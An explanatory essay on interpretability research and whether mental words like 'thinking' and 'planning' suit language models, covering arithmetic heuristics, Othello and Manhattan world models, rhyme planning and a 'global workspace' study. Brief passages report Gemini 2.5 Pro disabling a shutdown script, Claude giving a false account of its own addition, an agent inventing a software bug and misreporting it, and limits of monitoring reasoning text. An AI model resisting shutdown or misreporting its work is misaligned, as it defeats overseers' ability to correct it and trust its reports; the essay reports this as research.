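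Newer reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and later steps can use what they have written. But this text is still an output of the model. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, recommends reading the text while remembering that studies have found it isn't fully faithful to the model's internal process.

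### Bags of heuristics

Other models from the same period also seem to combine partial answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and found neurons that respond to simple patterns in an arithmetic problem and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180.

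Such rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68, and one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number from 140 to 165. Only 158, the right answer, gets three points, although no neuron does the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

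"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" examined the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama 3 8B and matched 91% of them to a type of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic predicted, which means many of the matched neurons could also do something else. The attention heads and MLP layers it identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic, but that figure doesn't measure how well the heuristics describe what those components do.

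*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a more unified method in three models. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles a line as it moves along it. To add a and b, some layers combine their helices into the helix for a + b, and later layers use it to produce the answer. This method extends the clock algorithm found in small networks that learned modular addition.

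The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. In a helix, a number's position along a line gives its rough size, and its position on a circle with ten steps gives its last digit. Neurons that take this helix as input could appear to follow separate rules, such as "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8". Nobody has shown that this happens, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

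### Othello

The same dispute has arisen over whether models learn the structure of a world or many local regularities. OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work in which researchers read the board state from the model's activations and changed its predicted moves by editing that represented state. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board.

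A model could still build this representation from narrow rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, describes one such rule. If someone plays on square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the model leans towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

The report also examined the 1,036 arrangements of pieces that can make a move legal. For about three-quarters of them, at least one neuron in three of the later layers almost perfectly detected a small group that included the arrangement. Switching off a single neuron in these layers typically changed the probability of its move by only a percentage point or two.

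A commenter on the report objected that a parallel algorithm can look like this too. A computer's adding circuit also consists of simple local operations, and the algorithm isn't visible in any one of them. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. For legal moves it could, since all 1,036 arrangements follow from one sentence: a player may move to an empty square next to a straight line of the opponent's pieces that ends in one of the player's own. But OthelloGPT seems to have learned the rule separately for different squares, so there is little reason to expect it to work on a larger board.

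*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested what Othello models had learned by looking at how they extrapolated from a small amount of new data. The models tended to rely more on which moves were legal than on the full state of the board. That could mean they never learned the full state, but research on a map of Manhattan suggests another explanation.

### A map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always predicted legal turns. But a street map reconstructed from their outputs looked little like the real one, and they performed badly when they had to take detours. This looked like strong evidence that the models had learned patterns in routes without learning the city's layout.

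Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the version trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 200 sampled cases, the model then chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

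The model sometimes failed to track the taxi's position. Its features for 4,516 intersections mostly share 244 dimensions, so they overlap, as in the superposition hypothesis. The signal for the current position weakened when the taxi had made many moves and was still far from its destination, a situation that hardly ever arose in training. Another intersection's feature could then be stronger, and the model would output a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real position.

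When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. Success on detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so most of the detour failures must have some other cause, or one that this repair didn't fix.

Intersections with the same legal moves also had similar features. A model can therefore group situations by their legal moves and still represent each one separately, which weakens the argument that the Othello models did not represent the full board. The earlier criticism is stronger for models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one such model, and that model failed every detour.

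### A behaviour, a mechanism or a degree?

"Memorising" can refer to a behaviour, such as reciting *Harry Potter*, to a mechanism, such as looking up the last digit of 6 + 9, or to the degree to which something is stored, such as 32 bits of a phone number. So people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model is memorising.

Memorising can also support a general ability. No general principle determines which streets meet in Manhattan, so the taxi model had to store the map piece by piece, but it can use that map for rides that were not in its training data.

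Newer models make it even less plausible that memorised text explains everything they do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The model couldn't have recited the solution, because nobody had written one. But it may well have relied on stored facts and narrow rules, as mathematicians do, and the result alone doesn't show how it combined them.

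Mechanistic findings make the word "memorising" more exact, but the word is still needed. A court deciding whether a model contains a copy of a novel can start from how much of the text the model reproduces, whatever circuit is responsible. But someone who wants to predict a model's mistakes needs to know what it has stored and how it uses it. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised addition implies that it will make errors on unfamiliar sums, but not which errors. If the model looks up the last digit and estimates the sum's size separately, a bad estimate should make the answer wrong by a multiple of ten.

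## Are words such as “thinking” still needed?

Researchers can often replace "memorising" with something more exact, such as a number of bits or a table of last digits. "Thinking", "planning" and "knowing" are harder to replace. We learn these words from dealing with other people, and applying them to a machine tends to bring in assumptions about human minds. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that we readily assume there is a mind behind a chatbot's fluent, responsive language because, for most of history, only people produced such language.

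Some researchers want to replace mental words with descriptions of mechanism. Others accept a mental word once someone has found a mechanism that does what the word describes. Still others, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, keep such words as long as they help people predict what a system will do.

### The case against mental words

Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines asking a man called Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Bob understands who is asking and why, and he could look at a map or ask someone else. The language model inside the chatbot only calculates which words are likely to come next. It does the same with "Twinkle twinkle", where "little star" is a likely continuation but not a fact about the world. Shanahan therefore thinks the model doesn't, in the full sense, know that Burundi is south of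 Rwanda. He doesn't object to using such words as shorthand, as when people say a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because nobody takes that seriously.

Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a system built to predict tokens could never have beliefs. He rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He asks when the word "belief" is appropriate, and his answer depends on what the system can do. People first learned to talk about beliefs in situations where someone could, for example, go and see whether a pot was full of water and then change what they said. A chatbot limited to text can't do this. He thinks the need for caution lessens as developers add images, web search, the ability to run code, or a robot body. Many current systems have some of these, so his argument gives less reason to avoid "believes" than it did in 2022.

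In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) make a narrower objection, to the common practice of calling the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer "thinking". To test whether the content of such text matters, they trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the path. A program can check every step of such a record, which is impossible with the rambling text of a commercial model.

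When the researchers paired each training maze with the record from a different maze, the trained models still solved new mazes with high accuracy. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The models seem to have benefited more from a consistent pattern than from the meaning of the steps. The length of a record was also a poor guide to effort. Models trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records for trivial mazes with nothing between start and goal.

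In another study by the group, people who couldn't check an answer themselves trusted it more when they also saw the model's intermediate text, whether or not the answer was right. This is a good reason not to present the text as an explanation. It is weaker evidence against the word "thinking", because the study tested the effect of showing people the text, not the effect of what the text was called.

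The maze models are very different from commercial ones, where reading the text as reasoning sometimes works. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning helped researchers work out why it had disabled a shutdown script. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim to what users can learn from the text, and exempt research on how the text helps the model. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) advises against relying on the text to monitor safety until there is better evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation. Claude's false account of how it does addition supports that advice.

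In a 2024 essay in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised the broader concern that metaphors influence how people use, study and regulate AI. If someone describes training as reading, for example, it can seem natural for copyright law to treat the model as a reader.

### When a mechanism fills the role

Engineers have used the word "memory" for computers for decades, and few people take it to mean that computers recall the past as humans do. The word is harmless because it refers to a specific function, storing information and retrieving it later, and engineers can point to the part that does it.

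Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take a similar approach to "understanding", which they treat as seeing connections. They tie different kinds of understanding to different mechanisms. A model understands a concept when one feature unites the various forms it takes. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features through facts and keeps track of changes. It understands a principle when a circuit replaces memorised cases. By this standard, a network that does modular addition by rotating around a circle understands something about it, unlike a table of all the answers. Beckmann and Queloz stress that models often use several mechanisms in parallel, which makes their understanding unlike a person's.

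The philosopher David Chalmers has set a more demanding goal, which he calls propositional interpretability. He wants researchers to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as a belief that it is raining or a goal of winning a game. Finding a feature for Texas is not enough, since the feature could be active on both "Dallas is in Texas" and "Dallas is not in Texas". Even finding a representation of the whole sentence wouldn't show whether the model accepts it, doubts it or is only quoting it.

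This approach leaves open how much of a role a mechanism has to fill. People who plan usually choose a goal, compare ways of reaching it, commit to one and revise it if it fails. A mechanism might do only one or two of these things, and nothing in the circuit determines whether that is enough to call it planning.

### Prediction and levels of description

Dennett judged mental words by how well they help us predict behaviour. He described the intentional stance as interpreting an entity's behaviour by treating it "as if it were a rational agent". Someone playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board. Working out the same moves from the code by hand would take far too long. Language models are in a similar position for now, because mechanistic accounts of them are too incomplete to replace predictions made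 in mental terms on many questions.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave a reason to think that words such as "thinking" would still be needed even if researchers had a complete circuit diagram. In his book *Vision* (1982), he distinguished what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It might represent numbers in decimal or binary, and it might be made of gears or a chip.

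Suppose a mechanical cash register has a worn gear and gives 14 for 7 + 8. We could predict that answer from a complete diagram of the gears. But we can call it a mistake only if we know that the machine is supposed to add, which isn't a fact about any gear. The description "it adds" also applies to a register that uses a chip, for which the gear diagram is useless.

The list of a language model's weights and operations is a complete low-level description of the model, but people learn very little from it. Circuits belong mostly to the middle of Marr's three levels, the algorithmic level. A perfect circuit diagram of Claude 3.5 Haiku would not apply to a model with different features, but a claim such as "it plans its rhymes" could be tested in both. Anthropic's interpretability team has put more emphasis on higher-level descriptions, such as translations of activations into text.

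Marr's argument supports higher-level descriptions in general, but these need not use mental words, as "it adds" shows. Geiger and colleagues hold that explanations should help to predict what a network does in new situations, which suggests a test for mental words. Such a word is worth keeping if it leads people to a new behaviour or intervention that the available mechanistic description did not predict. Any false predictions people make with it must count against it. A word can pass this test in one system and fail in another, as "reasoning" passed for Gemini's text but failed for the maze records.

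### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". In their attribution graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model was not improvising, as they had expected, by choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

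The researchers then intervened at each position in turn, suppressing these features and adding one for "green". Only changes at the line break affected the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" there, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, injecting "rabbit" changed the model's line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

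"Features at the line break make 'rabbit' more likely as the last word" is an accurate mechanistic description of part of this, but it doesn't cover the words in between. If the features are a plan, they should also affect the words leading up to "rabbit". The researchers therefore traced the word "like" in the middle of the line, and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted it through features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. A complete mechanistic account would have included this effect, but nobody had one, and thinking of the features as a plan gave the researchers a reason to look for it.

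The word also suggests things the experiments don't support. Someone who plans a rhyme usually keeps it in mind while writing the line, but these features were active only at the line break. The model doesn't need to keep them active, because later positions can retrieve the information through attention. A person would also drop a planned word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers injected "green" after a line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The injection may have been too strong to override, so this is only weak evidence that the model can't revise a plan, though the experiments give no evidence that it can.

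"Claude plans its rhymes" may also be too general, since planned words turned up in only about half of the poems. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests of planning in rhymes and question answering, which should make it easier to compare models.

### A workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a more ambitious comparison. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from global workspace theory, which describes the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run separately and without awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

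The researchers looked for something similar by asking which directions in a model's activations make it more ready to produce a given word. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates for each layer

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

where h is the residual stream at that layer and position, and h′ is the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. They average over 1,000 prompts, then use the model's own final step to convert the result into scores for words. The averaging matters. Suppose that a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 10 on a single prompt and has no effect on the other 999. Its average effect is 0.01. A direction that raises the score by 1 on every prompt has an average effect of 1, so the lens favours it.

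About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "ant" direction simply contains a little of "6".

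The effect depended on the task. In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
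| Say whether the language changes partway through, when a French sentence has been added | Yes | Yes |

So the model used the J-space to name the language and to reason about it, but not to write in it. Removing the ten strongest directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, while barely lowering it on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

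The same removal harmed the model's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold results the model would otherwise have to carry internally. If that is right, the content of the text matters here, unlike in the maze models.

### What the word "workspace" adds

In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda derives much of this without any neuroscience. A multi-step calculation needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, and if many circuits use the concept of basketball, it is efficient for them all to read it from the same direction. He finds the evidence for such a "cognitive space" compelling and considers the comparison with the brain the least interesting claim in the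 paper. He and his colleagues reproduced the core findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They did not reproduce the findings on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of a mistake or because the model was weaker.

If Nanda is right, the swaps of spiders and ants don't show that the word "workspace" is needed, since "shared intermediate results" predicts them too. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory, proposed tests that are more specific to it.

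In one test, based on research on deliberate control in people, researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it and asked it to name a different country. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the J-space made Claude wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. The same removal made little difference when the task was to name the implied country. It is surprising that removing a word's direction can make the model more likely to produce that word. The comparison with human control gave a reason to look for this effect that the definition of the lens did not.

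The theory also predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This fits the theory. However, the whole activation switched, not only its J-space part, and earlier researchers had found sharp boundaries in the middle layers of models without using a workspace to explain them.

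The paper also reports a training method based on the idea that a model reasons with representations of things it might say. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on ethical principles. They tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The model's average dishonesty score when summarising the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

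Nanda thinks the training's success is little evidence for this theory, because other theories could also have motivated the training. That seems right if we consider only the improvement, but the reversal is stronger evidence because it links the improvement to directions for words the model never had to write during the test.

### What it wrongly suggests

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in another of the commentaries, find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but less evidence that they form a unified stream, as the word "workspace" suggests. Representations for arithmetic and for creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms, and the lens could detect both simply because both make certain future words more likely. The human theory also describes separate specialised modules, which nobody has shown in Claude. A brain sustains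 its workspace with loops of activity, which a transformer doesn't have within a single pass through its layers.

The distinction between automatic and deliberate processing is also less clear than it sounds. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. With that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

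Individual words in the lens can mislead even more. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden concept still appeared in nearly every trial, and "damn" appeared in 82%. The instruction itself may have produced the "damn", and suppression succeeded too rarely to test whether the word instead shows that Claude noticed its failure and was annoyed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model was monitoring its thinking, but they call this interpretation speculative. A better test would use prompts on which suppression often works and check whether "damn" appears only when it fails.

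The lens also makes thought look more verbal than it may be, because it can only produce tokens from the model's vocabulary. On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", it showed the English word "big", and replacing "big" with "long" changed the Chinese answer to match. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model in some sense thinks in English. Lindsey and colleagues' earlier results for Claude 3.5 Haiku were more mixed. Features for "hot" taken from an English prompt also changed the answers to French and Chinese versions of the question, but the shared features had stronger direct connections to English outputs. Anthropic's summary for general readers described a shared space where "thinking can happen" before translation into a particular language, but "shared features that favour English outputs" is a more accurate description.

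The lens also falls well short of Chalmers's goal, because it produces a list of concepts without showing how they fit together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model treats "spiders have eight legs" as true or as an open question.

Because the theory is about consciousness, the word "workspace" can also suggest that Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does, and Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain.

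### Organisms, actors and parrots

Comparisons that avoid crediting a model with a mind can mislead too. As Naomi Saphra argued, the idea that models are grown instead of built suggests that they might contain leftovers from early training. Some neurons in image classifiers are such leftovers, but BERT's attention to grammar is not.

Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn against taking the comparison literally. Cells have membranes, and two biologists looking at the same tissue will see the same cells, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn mostly different features. Organisms also have a drive to survive because evolution favoured it, and training's resemblance to growth is no evidence that a model has one.

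Shanahan and others have suggested describing a chatbot's conversation as role play. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this as a way to describe humanlike dialogue without attributing a human inner life to the system. In the workspace paper, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in the lens at the start of Sonnet 4.5's reply when it played one of 40 other characters, but not when it answered as Claude. So the model seems to distinguish playing a character from its usual behaviour, which one wouldn't expect if all its conversation were role play. Its usual manner could still be a role that it doesn't represent as fiction.

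"Autocomplete" accurately describes what a model produces. Unlike "assistant", it also helps people predict that a model that has only learned to continue text may not answer a plain question. Shanahan explains that this happens because a question in a document is often followed by something other than its answer. Developers could get an answer by placing the question in a script between a user and a knowledgeable assistant. But "autocomplete" also suggests that the model looks only one word ahead, and the rhyming experiments contradict that.

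If language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, we would expect them to repeat their training data, as Llama 3.1 70B does with *Harry Potter*. Butlin and colleagues think the workspace results are strong evidence against the view that models only regurgitate learned associations. A model that had only learned to answer "eight" to a question about web-spinning animals would not have answered "six" when the unspoken concept "spider" was replaced with "ant".
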